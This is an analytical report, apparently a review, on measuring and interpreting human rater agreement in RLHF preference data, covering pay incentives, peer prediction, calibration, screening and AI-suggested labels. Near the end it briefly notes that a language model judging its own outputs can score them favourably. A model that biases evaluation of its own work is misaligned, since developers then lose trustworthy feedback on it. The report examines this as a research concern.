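Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs gets little practice with subtle differences. Their results partly support this. Training on the pairs with the highest agreement worked best for factual consistency, while training on a range of agreement levels worked best for coherence and relevance. But the randomly chosen set also contained a range of agreement levels, and the model trained on it did almost twice as well on factual consistency as the one trained on the deliberately chosen range. With only 2,000 items per set, some of these differences may be due to chance.

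Low-agreement items may still be useful for training, despite the poor result for them. Gooding and Mansoor's training formula compares the scores of both summaries in a pair, but it uses only which one was preferred, not the vote share. When 22 raters split 11–11, naming either summary as the winner trains the model on a preference that the raters as a group didn't have. Training on the vote share would avoid this.

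### Majority votes, averages and full consensus

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement in the same experiment. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale, with about three raters per response. They made five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models on each set. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1.

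| Rule | Result for ratings of 1, 1 and 4 | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 4 | −0.242 |
| Average and round | 2 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1 or 4 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | Response dropped | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though averaging also discards the spread of ratings. The experiment is therefore evidence against majority voting but hardly any against averaging.

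Majority voting may have done badly because it is poorly suited to a five-point scale. If three raters give 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, whereas the average of 3 reflects all three ratings. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which may explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating.

Full consensus had a different disadvantage. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so requiring them all to agree would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. The weak result could come from the small amount of training data, the loss of the contested responses, or both. Ali and colleagues could separate these explanations by training on an equally small random sample.

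The rule for handling multiple ratings had a larger effect on toxicity than the choice of raters. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the difference between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084. But a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model represents its raters' views more faithfully. Testing that would require asking different groups of people what they think of the trained models.

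### When several responses are acceptable

*Hidden Consensus* examines what a single winner leaves out when raters can approve more than one response. One of its examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

In the study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three responses, and three raters marked each response as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more raters. Choosing one winner for each of these prompts would discard the other acceptable responses.

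Raters approved 65% of all the responses, so we should expect many prompts to have more than one acceptable response. If each judgement were an independent random draw with a 65% chance of approval, a response would win at least two of three votes 72% of the time. At least two of a prompt's three responses would win such a majority about 80% of the time, which is almost exactly the 79% the study found. That result therefore doesn't show that groups of raters shared particular cultural interpretations. The reasons raters wrote down are better evidence. For example, some approved a response about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

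The researchers didn't train a model, so the study can't show how much of this variety RLHF would remove. A reward model can give two acceptable responses similarly high scores. Variety would be lost mainly in the next step, when reinforcement learning favours whichever response scores slightly higher. The study still shows that forced comparisons can't reveal whether the losing response was unacceptable or just a little less popular.

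### When the mean is the right target

A deployed model usually has to give each user one answer, even if its developer knows how much users' preferences vary. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the model can't tell which users prefer which. If it always gives A, 60% of users get the answer they prefer. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, that falls to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Matching the split makes sense for tasks where variety is valuable, such as suggesting story ideas, but it is a poor way to satisfy individual users.

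Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to use an ensemble, such as presenting several viewpoints together or choosing the model that best fits the user's stated preference. They accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly sensitive questions, though even a neutral answer can have a hidden slant.

The mean is a good target when raters are judging the same thing and differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that in this case the standard method ranks responses by their mean scores, if the errors are independent and equally variable for every response. Questions with checkable answers may come close to this case, unless raters share a misconception.

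The mean can also be right when people really do want different things. A developer might want the greatest total benefit across all users and accept that some lose a little so that others gain more. That developer should collect ratings and train the reward model to predict them, because pooled comparisons produce the Borda ranking instead. The ratings also have to mean roughly the same thing across raters.

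A mean is a worse guide when a few people could suffer serious harm. In the earlier example, a response that everyone rates 3 has the same mean as one that half the raters rate 1 and half rate 5. If the low ratings reflect dangerous medical advice, the first response is clearly better. If they reflect a dislike of bullet points, the second could be better for users who like them. The developer needs the individual ratings, and preferably the raters' reasons, to choose between the two responses.

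Averaging also makes little sense when raters have interpreted a prompt differently, because they are in effect answering different questions. The best response may then be to ask the user what they meant. To teach a model when to ask, a developer first has to find the prompts on which raters disagree.

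## How does the way raters are paid affect their agreement?

Pay can raise agreement by making raters more careful, which improves the data. It can also encourage raters to give the answer they expect others to give instead of their own opinion, which raises agreement but only makes the data look better. To tell these effects apart, a reader needs to know how much raters earn per hour and what they must do to earn it.

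The table shows how we expect five common ways of paying raters to affect their agreement. Developers can combine these methods, for instance by paying per task and adding a bonus.

| Basis of pay | Speed | Care | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | No reward for rushing | No direct reward for care | No reason to hide an opinion |
| By the task | Rewards rushing | Falls if care takes time | No reason to hide an opinion, but rushed raters may not form one |
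| Bonus for gold questions | Slower | Higher on anything that might be a gold question | Some pressure to give the "official" answer |
| Bonus for matching other raters | Depends on how easily raters can guess the majority view | Goes into predicting others | Strong pressure to hide minority views |
| Threat of losing work | Faster if the developer checks speed | Higher on whatever the developer checks | Pressure to avoid unusual answers |

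*How Humans Help LLMs* includes a simple model that shows how much carelessness can lower agreement. In it, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a rater who judges each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks a response at random. Suppose two raters do this independently, and would agree on a share A of comparisons if they were always careful. Their actual agreement P then satisfies

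2P − 1 = η²(2A − 1)

If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons when both are careful, but each is careful 80% of the time and guesses at random otherwise, they agree on 65% overall, and kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.29. Paying raters to be careful could bring agreement back to 73%. If a new payment scheme raised it to 85%, something besides care must have changed. If careful raters are evenly divided on a comparison, more care makes each rater more consistent with their own earlier answers but leaves agreement between raters at 50%.

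### Bonuses for gold questions

A company can see a rater's answers but not the effort behind them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game in which the company first announces a base payment and a bonus for doing well on n gold questions. The rater then decides how much effort to make, weighing the chance of a bonus against the work required.

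Making a test longer does less to separate careful raters from careless ones than it would if effort were fixed, because raters can adjust their effort to the test. Suppose the bonus requires 80% accuracy on a long set of gold questions. A rater who gets 95% right is almost certain to pass, so they can relax until their accuracy is only slightly above 80%. Luck then plays a large part in who gets the bonus.

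For this reason, adding gold questions helps less than one would expect from ordinary statistics. Liu, Cai and colleagues measure how far the company's benefit falls short of what it could achieve if it observed effort directly. With an all-or-nothing bonus and n gold questions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. If pay instead rises with each correct answer, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase reduces it by a factor of four, but the company has less control over the rater's effort.

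They also tested gold questions on 90 raters from Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each rater judged which response was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. For 45 raters, the checks were gold questions that looked like the other comparisons. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select. All 90 had the same base pay and could earn a bonus of half that amount by getting both checks right.

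When the checks were real gold questions, raters who passed both were right on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, while those who missed at least one were right on 81.1%. With instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real gold questions are better at identifying good raters.

The evidence for this is weak. The gap between passing and failing raters was 11.1 points with real gold questions and 7.0 with instructed checks. The 4.1-point difference is less than a third of one question per rater. One of the instructed checks told raters to select the more harmful response. A rater who read both responses, chose the safer one and overlooked the added sentence would have failed, which may have narrowed the gap for instructed checks.

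The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because every rater was offered the same bonus. Careful people are likely to do well on both the checks and the other comparisons, whatever their pay. To test the bonus, the researchers would need to give two groups the same hidden gold questions and offer the bonus to only one group.

The study also doesn't show how gold questions affect disagreement over taste or values, because the researchers used reward models to choose comparisons with fairly clear answers. A gold question needs a clear answer, or the developer would punish raters for a reasonable opinion. But if raters can't tell which items are gold questions, they may give the answer they think the developer wants on contested items too.

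Developers should also leave gold questions out when they calculate agreement. If raters agree on both gold questions and on 73% of the other seven, including the gold questions would raise the figure to 79%.

### Does higher pay improve ratings?

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Across the 148 usable responses, the lowest acceptable rate averaged $13.72 an hour. Of the respondents, 73% said bonuses would increase effort, and 49% said higher ordinary pay would. Some doubted that they would receive a promised bonus.

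One worker said that very high pay made people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others took them. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one worker explained that people also hurry through underpaid tasks to reach a decent hourly rate. Both kinds of rushing arise when developers pay by the task, so changing the basis of pay might help more than changing the amount.

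These are workers' accounts of their own behaviour, but experiments have also found some benefit from higher pay. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* describes an experiment on Prolific with rates from $7.25 to $14.50 an hour. At higher rates, fewer people dropped out and participants were more accurate on a simple task.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, found a smaller effect. They asked 307 people to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. Some could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. These raters took 27% longer per image than the others but were only slightly more accurate (80.1% versus 78.2%). The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for raters who had detailed rules.

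The rules appeared to matter much more than pay. Raters given detailed rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 74.9% for those given a one-sentence instruction. But a researcher had set the correct answers using the detailed rules, which required ramps to have a handrail. Raters who had never seen that rule could be marked wrong for a reasonable judgement, so the gap partly reflects how the researchers defined accuracy.

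Laux and colleagues also offered the bonus group more money and tied it to accuracy at the same time. A third group with a guaranteed extra £3 would have separated the two effects. It is also unclear how large the bonus seemed to raters. The instructions gave the base rate as £4.50 an hour, but according to the methods section, raters received £4.50 for a task that took less than five minutes on average, or about £58 an hour.

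Both experiments used tasks with right answers. They suggest that better pay can reduce mistakes, but not that it would make people agree about which of two acceptable responses is better.

### Paying raters to match each other

Raters might misreport their preferences to influence the combined score, but a bonus for matching other raters gives them a more direct reason to do so. Suppose 70% of a pool prefers response A and 30% prefers B, and the developer pays a bonus whenever a rater's choice matches that of another rater picked at random. If the others answer honestly, a rater who prefers B earns the bonus 30% of the time by choosing B and 70% of the time by choosing A.

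If everyone who prefers B reasons this way, all the raters choose A. Agreement rises from 58% to 100%, though nobody has changed their mind. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because kappa also rises, from 0.16 to 1, if the order of responses is random. Raters may also look very self-consistent, because they can predict the same majority view every time.

Some raters are paid a bonus for matching each other's answers. If they all believe that others prefer longer responses, they can earn it by choosing the longer one, even if few of them like it better. The agreement figure then measures how well raters predict each other's answers and is weak evidence of the responses' quality.

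A bonus for matching other raters does less harm when a rater's own judgement is the best guide to what the others will say. For example, someone who notices an obvious arithmetic error can expect other careful raters to notice it too. The incentive to hide an opinion is strongest on questions of taste or values, where raters may know that they are in the minority.

The bonus can also change which raters stay. Even if everyone answers honestly, raters with minority views earn less and may leave. If half of the 30% who prefer B left, agreement would rise from 58% to 71%. Dismissing raters for low agreement could have the same effect.

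### Peer prediction

Economists have designed payment rules, called peer prediction, that compare raters with each other but are meant to make honesty pay best. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the original method, from 2005, which pays raters according to how well their answers predict another rater's. If all raters start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, each earns the most by being honest, as long as the others are honest too. But raters may earn just as much if they all give uninformative answers.

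Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapted a later version to comparisons. It needs three responses and three raters. Rater i compares A with B, rater j compares C with B, and rater k compares C with A. Each report s is +1 if the rater prefers the first response named and −1 otherwise. Rater i's payment is

sᵢsⱼ − sᵢsₖ

This rewards i for matching j and penalises i for matching k. If i prefers A to B, that suggests A is strong and B is weak, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose i expects j to choose C 60% of the time and k to choose C 40% of the time. Reporting A then earns i 0.4 on average, while falsely reporting B loses 0.4. If all three always choose the first response, the bonus and penalty cancel out and i earns nothing.

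Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, honesty is the best choice when others are honest, and raters can't earn more by all adopting another strategy. The proof assumes that raters start out with similar tastes, have broadly consistent preferences across the three responses, and care only about average pay.

The first assumption fails when people hold opposing views. Suppose 30% of raters rank the responses in the opposite order from the rest, and know that they do. In the example above, an honest minority rater would lose 0.16 on average and could gain 0.16 by lying. The method therefore works worst when disagreement reflects a real difference in values, which is when a developer most needs honest answers.

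The model also leaves out shortcuts that ignore the rater's preference, such as all three raters choosing the longer response. If lengths are random and A is longer than B, C has a two-thirds chance of being longer than B but only a one-third chance of being longer than A. Rater i then earns 0.67 on average, more than the 0.4 they would earn by answering honestly.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive payment by reporting their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. But the researchers chose people of similar age and background to limit differences in taste, and they calculated the payments from existing rankings. They compared honest answers with random ones, not with guesses about what most people like, so the test doesn't show whether the rule prevents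 raters from hiding minority views.

Another shortcut is to copy answers from a language model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found that GPT-4's preferences could match a human rater's more closely than two experts' preferences matched each other. If raters are paid a simple bonus for matching another rater, one who copies GPT-4 could therefore earn more than an honest expert.

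One proposed way to avoid rewarding raters who copy a language model is for the developer to collect the model's answers too. Raters are then rewarded for how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers match across different questions to which the model gave the same answer. Raters who only copy the model agree about equally often in both cases, so they score close to zero.

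Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested three scoring methods on MultiPref by replacing some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. On average, a real rater scored higher than a cheater 65% of the time under simple agreement, 70% under ordinary peer prediction and 85% under the new method. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure for simple agreement was 40% or less, so it ranked cheaters above real raters more often than not.

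The developer and the cheaters both used GPT-4 in these tests, and the method is less effective if they use different models. Some real raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they were careless or had difficult items. They might equally have had unusual preferences, since the score still depends on agreeing with others. Nobody was paid under the new rule, so the study shows how well the rule detects cheaters but not whether it makes people more honest.

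Peer prediction usually assumes that raters value each extra point of their score equally. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out that if this is false, honesty may no longer be a rater's best strategy. For instance, a rater who will lose their job if they score below a certain level may care more about avoiding one bad result than about raising their average. Zhang and colleagues say existing methods avoid this problem only under strong assumptions, and they propose a rule that avoids it when there are two possible answers.

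A simpler alternative is to pay raters for self-consistency, which Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend using to monitor preference raters. *CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of labelled geological images, paid raters per image, plus a $1 bonus for each batch on which their consistency score passed a threshold. Paying for self-consistency doesn't penalize unusual opinions, but a rater can earn this kind of pay by always choosing the longer response.

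### Current pay and time limits

Reported pay varies widely. Mercor, which recruits people to train AI, told CBS News that its jobs pay an average of $105 an hour. Its listings offered $50 for general reviewing and up to $350 for psychiatric expertise. These are the company's own figures and advertised rates, so they don't show what people earn once unpaid time is counted.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a much lower figure, a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. At the median, three unpaid hours would reduce earnings to about $13.60 an hour. The survey covered several kinds of data work and may not be representative.

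More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In 2026, an anonymous communications specialist told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that a client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay when workers exceeded it. She said colleagues worried that one poor rating could end their contracts. This is one worker's account, so we can't tell how common such conditions are.

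Short time limits could raise or lower agreement. Suppose raters who normally agree 73% of the time have to rush a fifth of their comparisons. If they guess at random on those items, overall agreement falls to about 68%. If they all choose the longer response, it rises to about 78%, even though the ratings are less informative.

### Which pay facts should accompany an agreement figure?

| Pay fact | Why a reader needs it |
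|---|---|
| Typical hourly earnings, including unpaid waiting and training | Advertised pay may overstate what raters earn |
| Payment by the hour or by the task, with any time limit and the typical time taken | Rushed raters may guess or use the same shortcut |
| Conditions for each bonus, and who set the gold answers | Raters may have tried to give a particular answer |
| Whether disagreeing could cost a rater pay or work, and whether raters knew this | Agreement may reflect predictions of the majority view |
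| How many raters left or lost work, and whether the figure includes them | Agreement may have risen because dissenters left |

A developer who pays raters a bonus for matching other raters can test how much the bonus affects agreement. They could randomly assign some raters to judge the same items for a flat hourly rate with similar total earnings, and assure them that disagreement won't affect their pay or future work. Suppose agreement is 85% with the bonus and 70% without it. If both groups do equally well on hidden questions with known answers, extra care is unlikely to explain the difference, and 70% is probably closer to how much the raters really agree.

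## Does calibrating raters make their judgements better or only more alike?

Developers often train raters before they start and keep correcting them as they work. This process, called rater calibration, is meant to get everyone to apply the same standard. It makes judgements better if it clears up misunderstandings, but only makes them more alike if it teaches raters to set aside their own views. Agreement rises in both cases, and also when the developer hires people who already agree.

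### How OpenAI calibrated its raters in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues calibrated their raters because raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, including many that copied heavily from the original text. For the 2020 study, the researchers defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good, and trained raters to match their judgement.

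The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They also hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. Each new rater did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, the rater immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

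During the main work, the researchers measured agreement on the shared pool that made up 10–20% of each rater's comparisons, and showed raters cases where they had disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements on a video call. The researchers occasionally judged comparisons themselves to check each rater, and dismissed the weakest raters.

Explained answers and discussions can change how raters judge, while thresholds and dismissals change who is in the group. The study's agreement rates reflect the combined effect of these steps, so they don't show how much each contributed.

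### Agreement after discussion

The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, but this doesn't measure independent agreement, because each person had heard the other's opinion.

In the earlier calculation, two researchers who were each right 84% of the time agreed on 73% of comparisons. If one always adopted the other's answer, they would agree on 100%, but each would still be right only 84% of the time. Discussion can also improve accuracy, for instance when one person points out a false statement that the other missed. The 95% figure is compatible with both explanations.

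Agreement measured after a discussion is also weak evidence of reliability, since two new researchers who hadn't heard the discussion might still agree only 73% of the time. A developer can avoid this by calculating agreement from the answers each person recorded before the discussion. The answers people settle on afterwards can still go into the training data.

### Screening raters by agreement

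OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive content, rank responses, write answers to sensitive prompts, and say which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. On the first two tasks, the researchers compared candidates' answers with their own and used 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this screening as a sign that the raters were standing in for the researchers' judgement.

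Screening can raise agreement without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose 70% of candidates prefer short answers, as the researchers do, and 30% prefer detailed ones. The two groups favour opposite responses on half the comparisons and the same response on the other half. Each candidate chooses the response they favour 90% of the time.

Two candidates picked at random agree on 69% of comparisons. Candidates who prefer short answers match the researchers 90% of the time, while those who prefer detailed answers match them 50% of the time. If the test is long enough, requiring a 75% match with the researchers removes almost everyone who prefers detailed answers, and agreement among the remaining raters is 82%. A reader who sees only the 82% can't tell that the developer rejected almost a third of the candidates for having a different preference.

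In the InstructGPT study, the raters who produced none of the training data came from the same vendors as the screened raters but didn't take the screening test. They agreed with each other about five percentage points more often than the screened raters did, so high agreement didn't depend on OpenAI's screening.

However, this doesn't show that screening had no effect. The two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty, which can easily change agreement by five points. OpenAI also wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so its screening may have produced a more varied team than a test of agreement alone would have. OpenAI could have measured the effect of screening by asking accepted and rejected candidates to judge the same comparisons.

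### Removing misunderstandings or removing values?

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from raters' differing beliefs and experiences. They recommend practice rounds with feedback to reduce noise. But they warn against writing exhaustive rules for concepts that most people understand but can't define precisely.

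A study at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting high agreement, and they succeeded. But their system put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home recordings, in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would share that judgement, so the ratings were consistent but not valid.

A developer can check for this problem by giving the same instructions to new raters who weren't part of the calibration. If calibration has only clarified the instructions, the new raters should mostly agree with the calibrated ones. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters all agreed on whether stigma was present for 62% of items. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two returning raters, and all three agreed on only 39%.

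The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task or had a broader idea of stigma. The returning raters may also have developed shared habits that weren't in the instructions. Adding several newcomers would help separate these explanations. If the newcomers agreed with each other but not with the returning raters, the instructions probably didn't fully describe the standard the returning raters were using.

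In a related test of OpenAI's reward models, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained the models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group. This suggests the models hadn't merely learned individual raters' habits. But if all five groups had passed the same screening, the test doesn't measure how well the models would predict the choices of people OpenAI rejected.

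Developers can also compare agreement before and after training. In *SciEval* (2026), two science education researchers judged school lessons against written criteria. Their kappa rose from 0.227 to 0.724 after calibration, and reached 0.858 over the full annotation process. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two raters labelled psychological defence mechanisms in conversations over four rounds. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and updated the instructions. Their kappa in the four rounds was 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667.

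Practice alone may have much less effect on agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques before and after a long period of annotation work, and Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that discussion and clearer rules make raters converge more than experience does.

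A rise in agreement after training doesn't show whether raters understand the task better or have learned to give the trainer's answer. For each comparison, a developer could ask raters which response is better under the guidelines and which they prefer themselves. If agreement rises only on the first question, raters have learned the guidelines without changing their preferences. The developer could then decide which set of answers to train the model on.

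The clearest evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, such as whether a summary contains a false statement. If agreement and accuracy both rise on new questions of this kind, calibration has improved raters' judgement. If only agreement rises, raters may be making the same mistakes.

An expert's opinion is a weaker standard than a checkable fact. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven raters labelled chatbot responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then labelled responses again. The researchers compared the raters with each other and with three experts, which shows whether the raters moved towards the experts or only towards each other. But the experts could share a bias too. Even if calibration makes raters better at spotting false statements, it may not improve their judgements of tone or style.

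### Rating interfaces

The interface raters use can also affect how often they agree. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tested a new interface with six trained raters at Google. The raters had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries on an older interface. The new one made text easier to read and let them highlight every occurrence of a word in the article and its summaries.

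Average kappa for the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The raters had helped design the new interface, but they were unfamiliar with it, and they also had to rank several summaries instead of choosing one. The study can't separate these causes. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items, which suggests unfamiliarity explained part of the drop.

All six raters said highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some may have praised the tool to protect their jobs. Records of what raters do on screen are therefore a useful check on what they report.

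An interface can also encourage care without suggesting an answer. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to write down what they thought each summary meant before reading the original post. This helped raters notice ambiguities they might have missed if they already knew what the post said.

### AI-suggested labels

Some developers show raters an AI model's answer and ask them to correct it. This resembles calibration because all the raters see the same suggested answer before judging. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects subjective labels, with 410 raters across two sets of conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five raters labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism".

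One group of raters received no help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that mentioned AI, or already highlighted on the screen. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the raters also chose.

| Raters who chose GPT-4's label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

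The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show. A majority of raters applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with plain-text suggestions. Someone using the second set of labels could conclude that data mattered much more to the speakers.

Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the majority labels from unassisted raters were used as the correct answers. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text.

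The suggestions didn't save time, but most groups that saw them felt more confident about the task. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that suggestions improve judgement. GPT-4's suggestions may still have included relevant themes that unassisted raters had missed. Schroeder and colleagues also tested suggestions from another model, Llama, which offers a way to check. If suggestions help people see what is in the text, raters assisted by GPT-4 and by Llama should move towards the same labels, even where the models differ. If raters are only copying, each group should move towards its own model's labels.

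Tasks with factual answers show more directly that raters can agree and still be wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but told participants that an AI had produced them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a changed digit, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the task's rules.

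One correct figure also depended on a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted that figure. Two people picked at random would agree about it 67% of the time, close to the 70% for changed digits. But most people were wrong about this figure and right about the changed digits, so the agreement rates barely reflect the difference in accuracy.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Requiring participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure made them reject fewer correct and incorrect figures. Every participant saw suggestions, though, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

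Developers who show raters AI suggestions should say so next to any agreement figure. In the study of psychological defence mechanisms, the two raters labelled the main dataset independently and reached a kappa of 0.639. But they had both seen suggestions from the same AI system, which may have raised their agreement. Developers can measure any such effect by having some raters label a random sample without suggestions.

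### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Instead of training everyone to be equally strict, a developer can estimate how strict each rater is and adjust the scores. A common method is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to people's ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

ln[ P(score of c + 1) / P(score of c) ] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

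Here θᵢ is the quality of summary i, and ρᵣ is the severity (strictness) of rater r. The term δ_d is how hard it is to get a high score on criterion d, such as coherence, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next.

Suppose a lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a strict rater has a severity of +1, and the model's other terms cancel out for a particular summary at the step from 3 to 4. If the lenient rater gives the summary either a 3 or a 4, it will be a 4 about 73% of the time. For the strict rater, the figure is 27%. The model includes this difference in the raters' severity, so the summary's estimated quality isn't lower just because the strict rater judged it.

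To estimate how strict each rater is, the developer needs raters to judge some of the same items or to receive items at random. Otherwise, a rater who gives low scores might be strict or might have had bad responses to judge. Comparisons don't need to be adjusted for strictness, because it affects both responses equally.

Adjusting for severity can't fix every disagreement. In the stigma study, the three raters used the "stigma" label at such different rates that they could all have agreed on at most 58% of items. They all agreed on only 39%, so they must also have disagreed about which items were the most stigmatising.

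Severity can also reflect a rater's values. The psychiatrist who gave almost every AI response a 2 for boundaries did so because the responses didn't remind users that they came from an AI. Adjusting for severity would remove this objection as if it were only a personal tendency to give low scores, when it might be a reason to change the AI model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit between the Rasch model and the ratings as information about the raters, the items or the concept. But a rater who is equally strict about everything can fit the Rasch model well, so a good fit doesn't show that the adjustment is harmless.

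The standard adjustment also assumes that each rater is equally strict about everything they judge, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes may be unrealistic. Suppose a rater is strict about medical advice (a severity of +1) and lenient about stories (−1), and judges equal numbers of each. Their average severity is about 0, so the adjustment changes almost nothing.

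### Confidence thresholds for each rater

Raters also differ in how they express confidence. One may choose the end of the scale only when certain, while another chooses it for most comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point confidence scale and set a separate threshold for each rater, so that judgements above it would agree with the researchers 80% of the time on average.

They used only these high-confidence judgements to choose between reward models. For training, they kept the others as well, since dropping them hadn't helped.

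Such thresholds measure agreement with the researchers as well as certainty. A rater whose firm views differ from the researchers' might never reach 80% agreement, and their judgements would then have no influence on which reward model the developer chose. The developer could instead set each rater's threshold by self-consistency, for example at the confidence level above which the rater repeats 80% of their own choices. This would filter out guesses without penalising raters for disagreeing with the researchers.

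## What changes when raters judge the outputs of the model being trained?

Even well-calibrated raters will agree less often if the responses become harder to tell apart. This can happen during RLHF, because developers collect new comparisons of the model's responses as it trains, and two responses from one model tend to be close in quality. Raters may also agree more often, but on answers that are convincing and wrong. If a developer replaces human raters with a language model that judges its own outputs, the scores can favour those outputs and show very little of the disagreement among human raters.

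### Agreement on close pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two raters agree less often as the gap between the responses' scores shrinks.

| Score gap | Raters who prefer the better response | Two raters agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% | 0.01 |

The raters are equally careful in all three rows. At a gap of 2, the majority of three raters picks the better response 96% of the time. At a gap of 0.2, it would take about 270 raters to reach 95%, although picking the wrong response matters less when the two are nearly equal.

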